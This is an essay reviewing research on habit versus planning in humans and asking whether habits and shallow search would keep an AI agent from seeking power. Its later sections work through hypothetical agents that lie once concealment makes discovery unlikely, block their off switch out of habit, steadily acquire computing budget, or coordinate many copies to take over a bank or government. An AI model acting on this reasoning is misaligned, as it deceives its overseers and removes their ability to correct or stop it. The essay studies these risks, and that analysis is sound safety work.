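Devaluation tests whether an action depends on its expected result. The two-step task estimates how much habit and planning each contribute to a series of choices. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) introduced the best-known version in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*.

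A player first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and symbol B has the reverse odds. Each screen offers two more options, and the player either wins money or gets nothing. The chances of winning change slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

Suppose she chooses A, unexpectedly lands on the blue screen, picks an option there and wins. A habit learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because choosing A ended in a reward. A planner becomes more likely to choose B, because B is more likely to lead back to the blue screen.

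With some numbers, suppose that every option had a value of 0.5 before this win and that the learning rate α is 0.2. The winning option on the blue screen rises to

0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

The habit learner makes the same correction to A, so its stored values are now 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. The planner works out the values from the chances of reaching each screen:

planned value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

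planned value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

Daw and colleagues assumed that people might combine the two, with a weight w on planning:

value = w × planned value + (1 − w) × habit value

If w is 0.39, A is worth about 0.57 and B about 0.53, so the player leans toward A even though she knows it rarely leads to the blue screen. She would lean toward B only if w were above about 0.71.

Seventeen people played 201 rounds each. As a group, they showed both habit and planning. Fourteen showed a clear effect of habit and 10 showed a clear effect of planning, including 7 who showed both. The median w, the weight on planning relative to habit, was 0.39.

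The weight describes choices between unfamiliar symbols for small sums, so it doesn't mean that people plan 39% of what they do. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original task gave players no real incentive to plan, unlike a later version in which planning earned them more. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn to adjust their strategy to the demands of the task, and concluded that those demands do guide the choice between habit and planning. A low weight may therefore partly reflect a sensible decision not to plan.

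### Confusion that looks like habit

A player might also plan with a mistaken idea of how the game works. *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) simulated players that always planned but held false beliefs. For example, some believed that choosing a particular symbol was unlucky and halved the value of whatever came next. The usual analysis wrongly classified these players as relying partly on planning and partly on habit.

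Feher da Silva and Hare then gave real players a story that explained the rare transitions. One version involved a magic carpet and the other a spaceship, with the same probabilities as before. They compared the results with the original experiment and with a much larger replication by Kool and colleagues:

| Version of the task | Median w | Range of the middle half of players |
|---|---|---|
| Daw and colleagues, 17 people | 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.59 |
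| Kool and colleagues, 206 people | 0.27 | 0.00 to 0.66 |
| Magic carpet story | 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| Spaceship story | 0.79 | 0.51 to 0.85 |

With a w of 0.76, the player in the example would switch to B. Even this weight may understate how much people plan, since someone who always plans can get a w below 1 by misunderstanding part of the game. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020) concludes that people who receive detailed instructions show little, if any, simple habit learning.

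That conclusion may be too strong, because 59 students in Madrid who heard the magic carpet story still showed a mixture of habit and planning. Leaving out those who had misunderstood the game didn't change the result.

People are much less likely to plan when nobody explains the game to them. In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) gave 67 healthy volunteers a simpler version and let them work out its structure for themselves. After two sessions of 300 rounds, only 10 showed clear signs of planning in the third. The researchers then explained the game to 41 of those who weren't yet planning, and 21 of them began to plan. Of the 16 who got no explanation, only one did.

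Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues also tested whether three kinds of confused planner could explain the earlier choices. All three fitted the data worse than the standard accounts, including simple habit learning. So although false beliefs can produce choices that look like habit, they don't fully explain such choices.

Even in the first session, the volunteers took about 0.40 seconds to respond after a common transition and 0.51 seconds after a rare one, so they had some expectation of what would come next, but most of them didn't use it to choose. A person can apparently have part of a world model and not plan with it, and an explanation from someone else can do more to get them to plan than hundreds of rounds of practice.

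It is also unclear whether the two-step task and devaluation tests measure the same thing. *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control* cites a study in which people who planned more in the two-step task were also better at withholding responses to devalued outcomes, but their habit scores in the task did not predict this ability. In the phone-app study, an exploratory analysis even linked habit learning, as measured in the two-step task, with behaviour that did respond to devaluation. Both tasks may measure planning fairly well but habit rather badly.

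### When is it worth stopping to think?

If people have both stored values and a world model, something has to determine which one controls an action. In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain relies on whichever system's estimates of the available actions' values are less uncertain.

A planner can make good use of a few experiences, while a habit learner needs many repetitions before its stored values become reliable. Suppose the uncertainty in a stored value after n repetitions is 1/√n, while errors in the planner's calculations keep its uncertainty at 0.2. Habit becomes the more reliable guide when

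1/√n < 0.2

which is after 25 repetitions. In a world that keeps changing, the stored values never become this reliable. The two-step task has this feature, and Daw and colleagues found no significant shift toward habit as their game went on.

*Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes a related experiment by Gläscher and colleagues that did find a shift away from planning. People first learned which choices led where, and only then were told what each destination was worth. They had to plan to choose well straight away, and they did, but the influence of planning on their choices soon declined.

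Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, add the cost of time. In their model, the habit system stores a range of possible values for each action, and planning reveals the exact value after a delay. The agent stops to plan only if

value of exact information > average reward per minute × minutes of thought

Exact information is valuable only if it might change the choice. Suppose a woman's usual route to work is worth 10 to her. She has tried another road a few times and thinks it is worth either 5 or 11, with equal probability. If it is worth 11, finding out would gain her 1, and if it is worth 5, finding out would gain her nothing. The information is therefore worth

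0.5 × (11 − 10) + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

If working this out takes half a minute and her time is usually worth 0.6 a minute, she gives up 0.3 by thinking, and she does it. On a busy morning, when her time is worth 2 a minute, she would give up 1, so she takes her usual route without working it out. After more trips, she knows that the other road is worth between 7 and 9. Nothing she could find out would change her choice, so she drives to work without thinking about the route.

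Rats behave a little like this. At a junction in a maze, they often pause and look back and forth between the paths, but they do so less after long training. The model also predicts that an animal with two equally good options will keep responding to changes in value however long it trains, because the ranges of its two stored values still overlap. This might explain some failures to induce habits, since participants often had two keys or pedals to choose from. But the snack experiment made only one key available at a time, and it produced no habits either.

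The model does not explain well how people respond to news they hear from others. It predicts that a regular customer would not stop to think before going to her café, even after hearing that it had closed, because her stored value for it is very precise. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not easily account for information that reaches only the planning system, such as spoken instructions.

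Time pressure doesn't fully explain why uninstructed people fail to plan. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues gave 20 more volunteers a slower version of their game, with enforced delays that reduced the benefit of hurrying. By the third session, only 3 of the 20 showed clear signs of planning. The others may not have understood the game well enough to plan, which extra time would not have fixed.

Researchers also disagree about whether habit and planning compete at all. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes the standard view that they do and an alternative in which they work together at different levels. For example, a man might think about visiting his sister and decide to drive to her house, then change gear and check his mirrors from habit. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, 2026) reports a study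 of 60 people who learned habitual sequences of actions while pursuing goals that sometimes agreed with the habit and sometimes conflicted with it. As the title indicates, how the two kinds of control interacted depended on the context.

### Plans that begin with a loss

Someone who stops to plan still can't consider every possible sequence of actions. With two options at each of eight steps, there are 2⁸ = 256 sequences. Ruling out one of the two first options removes 128 of them, which saves a lot of work but may also remove the best plan.

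Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, found that people tended to stop evaluating a sequence of actions once it included a large loss, even when this was a very poor way to plan. Huys and colleagues call this pruning "Pavlovian" because it seems to be a reflex that the loss triggers rather than a strategy that people choose for its results.

Pruning differs from loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Suppose one plan loses 70 and then wins 300, while another wins 20 twice. The first has a total value of 230 and the second only 40. Someone who counts losses double still chooses the first plan, because

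300 − 2 × 70 = 160

Someone who stops planning at the loss of 70 never considers the 300 that follows, so she takes the 40. Huys and colleagues found evidence of this pruning beyond any effect of loss aversion.

This reflex would discourage ambitious plans of every kind, including both long ruthless schemes and medical degrees, since most of them begin with some sacrifice. People do study medicine, and Byrnes's Approval Reward could explain how they overcome the reflex, but the pruning experiment did not test this.

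### How many moves ahead?

Researchers often measure planning depth with a version of four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, which used it to study people with damage near the front of the brain.

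Looking at every sequence of five moves from an empty board would mean considering

36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32 ≈ 45 million

sequences. Nobody does this, so researchers fit a computer model to people's moves and infer how much of the game they must have searched. The model explores the most promising moves further and uses a value function to score the positions where it stops. According to *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, a model of this kind describes people's decisions well both in the laboratory and online.

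Using this method, van Opheusden and colleagues reported in 2023 that players looked further ahead as they became more expert. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* based its expert model on data from people who had played for hours. To match them, the model expanded the tree of possible moves 636 times before each decision and searched about five moves deep, which is three of the player's own moves and two of the opponent's.

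The same paper argues that people think about an unfamiliar game much more simply, with quick simulations that look less far ahead and a cruder idea of which positions are good. Practice therefore seems to improve both the search and the value function. A player who can recognise a strong position at a glance also has less need to search beyond it.

How far ahead people plan can also vary with the problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people used their phones to trace a path through a grid, collecting every gem without visiting any point twice. They could solve some puzzles by always going to the nearest gem, but in others this led to a dead end, and they had to plan up to eight gems ahead. The paper concludes that people adapt how far ahead they plan.

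### From minutes to years

These experiments last between an hour and a few days, while a plan to build a company or take over a government may last for decades. Planning depth is measured in steps, and people can make the steps as large as they like, so a limit of five moves on a board doesn't imply a limit of a few days in life. A student who intends to pass chemistry, get into medical school, qualify and open a clinic has looked only four steps ahead, but those steps may cover 15 years.

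But large steps are harder to predict than moves in four-in-a-row, where the rules never change and a player can see the whole board. If each of the student's four steps has a 70% chance of going as she expects, the whole plan has about a 24% chance. She can plan again whenever something goes wrong, as players do after every move. Success over many years therefore depends heavily on whether a person keeps returning to the same goal, which a game that ends in minutes can't measure.

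Laboratory habits may be an equally poor guide to long-standing ones. In *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits*, Webb and colleagues trained people for five days to respond automatically to a target, then had them form if-then plans, such as "if I see this, I will do that". The plans disrupted the response learned in the laboratory, but the same method did not break their smoking habits.

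The evidence therefore only partly supports Byrnes's claim about poor planning. People consider a tiny fraction of their options, drop plans that begin badly, and often fail to plan in a game that nobody has explained to them. But they plan much more once they understand the situation, and they get better with practice. A politician who has spent years learning and practising his job may shake hands and give speeches largely from habit while still working toward an office he decided to seek twenty years earlier.

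## Would habits and limited search keep an artificial agent from seeking power?

A brain-like agent might have the same limits as people. It couldn't consider every option, so it might act mostly on stored values and look only a few steps ahead. Seizing control of a bank or a government takes many steps, most of which bring no reward by themselves. Byrnes argues that search settles on any means that works, but an agent with these limits would rarely consider a plan like this. Even if it did, it might see little reason to prefer the plan to its ordinary work.

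### Solving a problem once and reusing the answer

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes two ways for an AI to find good actions. In direct optimisation, the AI works out each answer afresh, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves. In amortised optimisation, it learns from many solved examples how to go straight from a new situation to an answer. The learning takes a lot of computing, but the AI can use what it learned many times. If learning takes as much computing as 10,000 searches and each later answer takes almost none, the AI starts to save computing after about 10,000 uses.

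These two methods correspond roughly to planning and habit, and Millidge expects them to differ in safety. With enough computing power, an agent that searches for a new solution each time can do things completely unlike anything it did before. An agent that applies stored solutions can only generalise from its training, so it will probably act in a new situation much as it has before. If its training examples contain little dangerous behaviour, extra computing power may even make it safer, because it will copy those examples more accurately.

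Millidge thinks a general AI will probably combine planning with stored solutions and rely mostly on the stored solutions, though he is still very uncertain about this. Stored solutions take much less computation to use. Planning also works badly when there are huge numbers of possible actions and the agent can see only part of its world, and anyone running a company faces both problems.

### From thermostats to mining empires

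Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that systems can be goal-directed to very different degrees. A thermostat tends to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and a cleverer one might also open and close the windows. At the extreme, a system might buy research, influence its owner's culture and build a vast mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. Always choosing the best possible action would take more computing power than any physical system has, so every real agent falls short of that extreme.

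Grace thinks many useful systems could fall well short of it. She imagines a robot that runs entirely on reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". Enough of these rules could keep a house tidy, but the robot would not look for new ways to do so, and none of its reflexes would lead it to improve itself.

A brain-like agent plans, so it would be more goal-directed than this robot. But Grace also describes AI systems that make business plans and forecasts for Walmart without trying to manipulate everyone's brains, because that isn't the kind of behaviour they learned. An agent that relied mostly on stored solutions might behave like these systems.

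Such an agent might try to make itself more consistent, as Grace's earlier work on coherence suggests, but it could fail. Suppose it likes apples more than bananas, bananas as much as oranges, oranges more than pears, and pears more than apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences will still be circular.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that existing work already answers Grace's objections, or that a slightly different argument for AI x-risk avoids them. Grace's main point about degrees of goal-directedness seems right. She says that the pressure towards pursuing goals has some finite strength and that disaster requires some minimum degree of goal-directedness, and nobody has measured either.

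### The discomfort of pretend violence

Stored values might also make an agent avoid harm directly. The psychologist Cushman (2013) proposes that people make moral judgments in two ways, which correspond to planning and habit. They consider what an action will lead to, and they also attach a value to the action itself, based on what usually followed it in the past. For example, pushing people has often led to tears and punishment, so the thought of pushing someone feels bad even when the push would do some good.

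Cushman, Gray and colleagues, in *Simulating Murder*, had already tested whether typically harmful actions feel bad when they harm nobody. One group of their 108 participants performed five pretend acts of violence. They hit a man's shin with a hammer, though he wore a pipe under a fake trouser leg. They also smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica handgun in the man's face, drew a rubber knife across his throat, and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. A second group watched someone else do these things. A third did similar but nonviolent things, such as cutting a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife.

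The researchers measured how strongly each participant's blood vessels resisted the flow of blood, which tends to increase under unpleasant stress. The average changes from a resting level were:

| Group | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend harm | 75 | 47 |
| Watched pretend harm | 34 | 10 |
| Performed harmless acts | 29 | −28 |

If people had reacted only to the thought of a victim's pain, watching the acts should have affected them about as much as performing them. The researchers left out 33 participants because of faulty equipment and other problems, so the groups were small. Participants knew that nobody would get hurt, and although the acts made them uncomfortable, only one refused to do any of them.

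An aversion of this kind could restrain an AI because it doesn't depend on a forecast of getting caught. In the hidden-fault example, an honest report was worth 0.80 and early training gave lying a stored value of 0.55. Once the AI is so good at concealment that it expects only a 1% chance of discovery, its planner values a lie at 0.94. If it combines the two values as people seem to in the two-step task, with a weight w on planning, it lies when

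w × 0.94 + (1 − w) × 0.55 > 0.80

which requires a w above about 0.64. At 0.39, the median weight that Daw and colleagues found, the AI would still tell the truth.

But the AI would have to acquire this aversion somehow. Cushman compares his account to one by James Blair, in which children find other people's distress unpleasant and so come to dislike whatever actions cause it. Psychopaths react less to distress and have trouble learning from bad results. An AI whose reward function ignored distress would come to dislike only the actions that its supervisors punished. Cushman's theory also predicts that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgments, but there is little direct evidence for this so far.

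A more serious problem is that stored aversions may not cover unfamiliar kinds of harm. As Cushman and colleagues point out, signing a torture order or pressing a button to drop a bomb doesn't look or feel like violence. An AI would probably seek power by sending messages, moving money and copying files, which it would also do in its ordinary work.

Cushman thinks that stored values can also attach to abstract things, including the subgoal of harming a person. This could explain why most people would divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, but wouldn't push someone in front of it. Pushing makes the harm part of the plan, while diverting the trolley causes it as a side effect. Similarly, an AI with a stored aversion to deceiving people might reject any plan that required deception, but still accept one that left a city without electricity as a side effect.

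### A reward of 10 after five steps

A simple example shows when shallow search prevents an agent from seeking power. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now, or begin work that secures a resource, such as a large computing budget, and pays 10 after five steps. If its discount factor is 0.9 a step, the second option is worth

10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.9

An agent that searches all five steps would choose the resource. An agent that searches only three steps, and gives no value to the situation where its search stops, finds work but no reward, so it scores the second option at 0 and takes the reward of 1 instead.

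Now suppose the agent has learned that holding the resource at step three is worth 8.1. The same three-step search then gives

8.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 5.9

and the agent chooses the resource. It still can't see the final reward, but it doesn't need to.

Temporal-difference learning can produce the 8.1. If we set the learning rate to 1 for simplicity, the first success teaches the agent that the final position is worth 10. On the second success, the value of the position before it rises to 9, and on the third, the value of the one before that rises to 8.1. Cushman notes that an agent can learn a whole path this way without knowing why the early steps are good. Similarly, dopamine neurons in monkeys at first fire when juice arrives, and later fire at the signal that predicts it.

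People who ask for a pay rise seldom work out what they will buy with it, because having more money already seems good to them. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead could come to value computing power, passwords or influence in the same way if these had often led to reward. In many jobs they would often lead to reward, because they help with almost any task.

### Routes the agent has never tried

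The agent can only learn the 8.1 from experience if it reaches the final reward, and at first it has no reason to go there. Suppose each of the five steps requires an unusual action that the agent tries one time in ten. It will complete all five by chance once in

10⁵ = 100,000

attempts, and it needs about 300,000 attempts to succeed three times. A program practising a board game can easily play that often. An agent trying to take over a bank can't, because people would notice long before it succeeded even once. This is the best reason to expect habits and shallow search to prevent a takeover.

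The protection is weaker if the agent generalises. In the example, the second option beats a reward of 1 now if the resource's stored value is above about 1.4, which is only 17% of 8.1. If an agent has learned to value control over its own computers at 8.1, and control over a rival's computers seems even one-fifth as good, it will pursue control over the rival's computers too. Millidge doubts that stored solutions generalise very far from training. A commenter on *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* objected that this may be a limitation of current machine learning methods, not of stored solutions in general.

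An agent can also find a new route to something it already values, because only the end of the route needs to be familiar. If it knows that money is good and a three-step search finds an untried way to get some, the search gives that route a high score straight away.

Finally, an agent can learn from people's successes. Cushman describes evidence that people's stored values change when they watch others or hear advice, though the brain signals seem weaker than those from direct experience. People are averse to shooting someone in the face even though few have ever done it. An agent that had studied how companies and politicians gained influence might learn to value influence before having any.

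### Ways to look further ahead

Habits can also store the results of earlier planning. Suppose the agent searches all five steps while idle at night. It finds the reward of 10 and stores a value of 5.9 for starting work on the resource. The next morning it starts that work without searching. The Dreamer agents learn similarly, by practising inside their world models, and then act without search.

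Chess programs can play strongly by using a trained network to choose each move, with no search during the game. The network may have learned from the moves or judgments of a program that did search. So an agent can act from habit and still follow a strategy that took deep planning to discover. Such habits could also weaken a stored aversion to lying, because the agent might imagine a successful lie many times before telling one.

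Some networks may learn to plan internally, as the Sokoban agent did. Millidge thinks this is hard for the language models he discusses, because they perform a fixed number of operations for each word they produce. But he adds that a scratch pad, where a model can write down intermediate results, makes it easier to pass information from one round of calculation to the next.

Developers can also give an agent more computing power. If there are ten options at every step, a three-step search covers 1,000 sequences and a five-step search covers 100,000. A hundredfold increase would therefore be enough to make the agent in the example choose the resource, even without a stored value. Better habits can achieve the same thing more cheaply. If the agent learns to ignore all but the three most promising options at each step, a five-step search covers only

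3⁵ = 243

sequences, fewer than the original three-step search. AlphaGo combined search with learned judgments for this reason.

Written plans can also extend a limited search. The agent could search three steps, write down where it ended up, and later search two more from there. In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes doubts that notes can replace learning. He thinks people would never invent linear algebra if each worked for only an hour and left notes for the next. This is a good reason to doubt that notes alone would produce new sciences, but a plan to gain money or allies can use concepts the agent already has.

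Organisations extend foresight further. Suppose an agent can plan only three steps ahead, but its manager treats three of those steps as one and also plans three ahead. The manager then covers nine of the smallest steps. With four levels of this kind, the organisation covers

3⁴ = 81

although no member looks more than three steps ahead. Byrnes argues that if someone could build one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, they could almost certainly run a million copies that worked together and shared what they learned.

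Grace agrees that groups matter more than individuals, but draws a more reassuring conclusion about a single AI. She points out that the Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with von Neumann's help, so an AI somewhat cleverer than a person shouldn't expect to outdo a whole society. It would also depend on people for access, legal rights and income. But she guesses that AI systems would share information and coordinate better than humans, which makes her argument less reassuring if there are many of them.

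Byrnes also mentions Stalin, who gained control of 200 million people with one human brain. So the limits on human planning don't make it impossible to gain that much power. But we can't infer from one case how often planners with these limits succeed, and most people who want to rule a country never do.

### Would developers pay to keep an agent shallow?

Developers could relax most of these limits, so much depends on whether they would want to. Grace argues that people want an AI that can decide for itself how to reach an objective, because that saves them work, but they don't want unpleasant surprises. Employers, for example, often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace therefore expects developers to stop well short of the most goal-directed systems, but thinks they would probably still go further than is good for society, because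 other people would suffer some of the harm.

Suppose a shallow agent earns a company 10 a year and does no damage. A deeper one earns 14 but causes expected damage of 6, of which the company pays a third. The company compares

14 − 2 = 12

with 10 and chooses the deeper agent. Society as a whole gains only 14 − 6 = 8 from it and would be better off with the shallow one. If the law made the company pay for all the damage, it would choose the shallow agent too. But this works only for damage that a company can survive and a court can assess, which excludes a successful takeover.

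Byrnes expects market pressure to lead to deeper agents. He argues that AIs able to work out new things on their own would have a quadrillion-dollar market, so someone will build them unless others stop it by force. A commenter suggested first running an AI's policy in its world model to check whether it would kill large numbers of people. Byrnes replied that a company that kept pausing its AI for such research would lose to a competitor running 100,000 AIs at full speed.

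Neither Grace nor Byrnes cites evidence about what developers choose when foresight and safety conflict, and they may both be right about different products. A robot that tidies houses doesn't need to plan years ahead. For a large, slow task such as scientific research, a person could do the long-term planning and leave the smaller steps to AI tools that plan only a short way ahead. Grace thinks this might be nearly as good as using a goal-directed AI. She compares it to a large financial decision, where being quick at mental arithmetic is little advantage because anyone can take the time to use a calculator. The arrangement would work less well when events move too fast for people to keep up, and it wouldn't work for a customer who wanted an AI to run a company without human help.

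### What the limits prevent

Habits and shallow search make one kind of power-seeking less likely, namely long, original schemes whose early stages bring no reward and resemble nothing the agent has learned to value. The clearest example is a secret plan to take over a country, starting with years of apparently pointless work. This protection ends if someone gives the agent more computing power, better notes or many copies of itself to work with.

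Other kinds of power-seeking need very little foresight. Like the warehouse robot, an agent that looks only one step ahead can predict that it will get no reward once it is switched off. An agent that had often gained reward by keeping its equipment running might block its off switch out of habit.

An agent can also gain power gradually without ever planning to. If each request for more computing power helps it do its job, it will learn to keep asking. If its budget grows by 10% every three months, then after ten years it will be

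1.1⁴⁰ ≈ 45

times as large. The agent looks only three months ahead each time, and so might the managers who approve the requests.

A lack of interest in the distant future would be a stronger restraint than an inability to foresee it. Grace notes that a player who cares only about winning a timed chess game has no reason to start saving money for better chess lessons. In the resource example, lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5 makes the second option worth only

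10 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.3

so the agent takes the reward of 1 however far ahead it can search. More computing power wouldn't change this choice, although the agent would still have a reason to block its off switch. Grace doubts there would be much demand for AIs with goals a hundred years away, since people seldom plan that far ahead themselves. But people do often have goals several years away, and an AI that runs a company for them would need to care about those years too.
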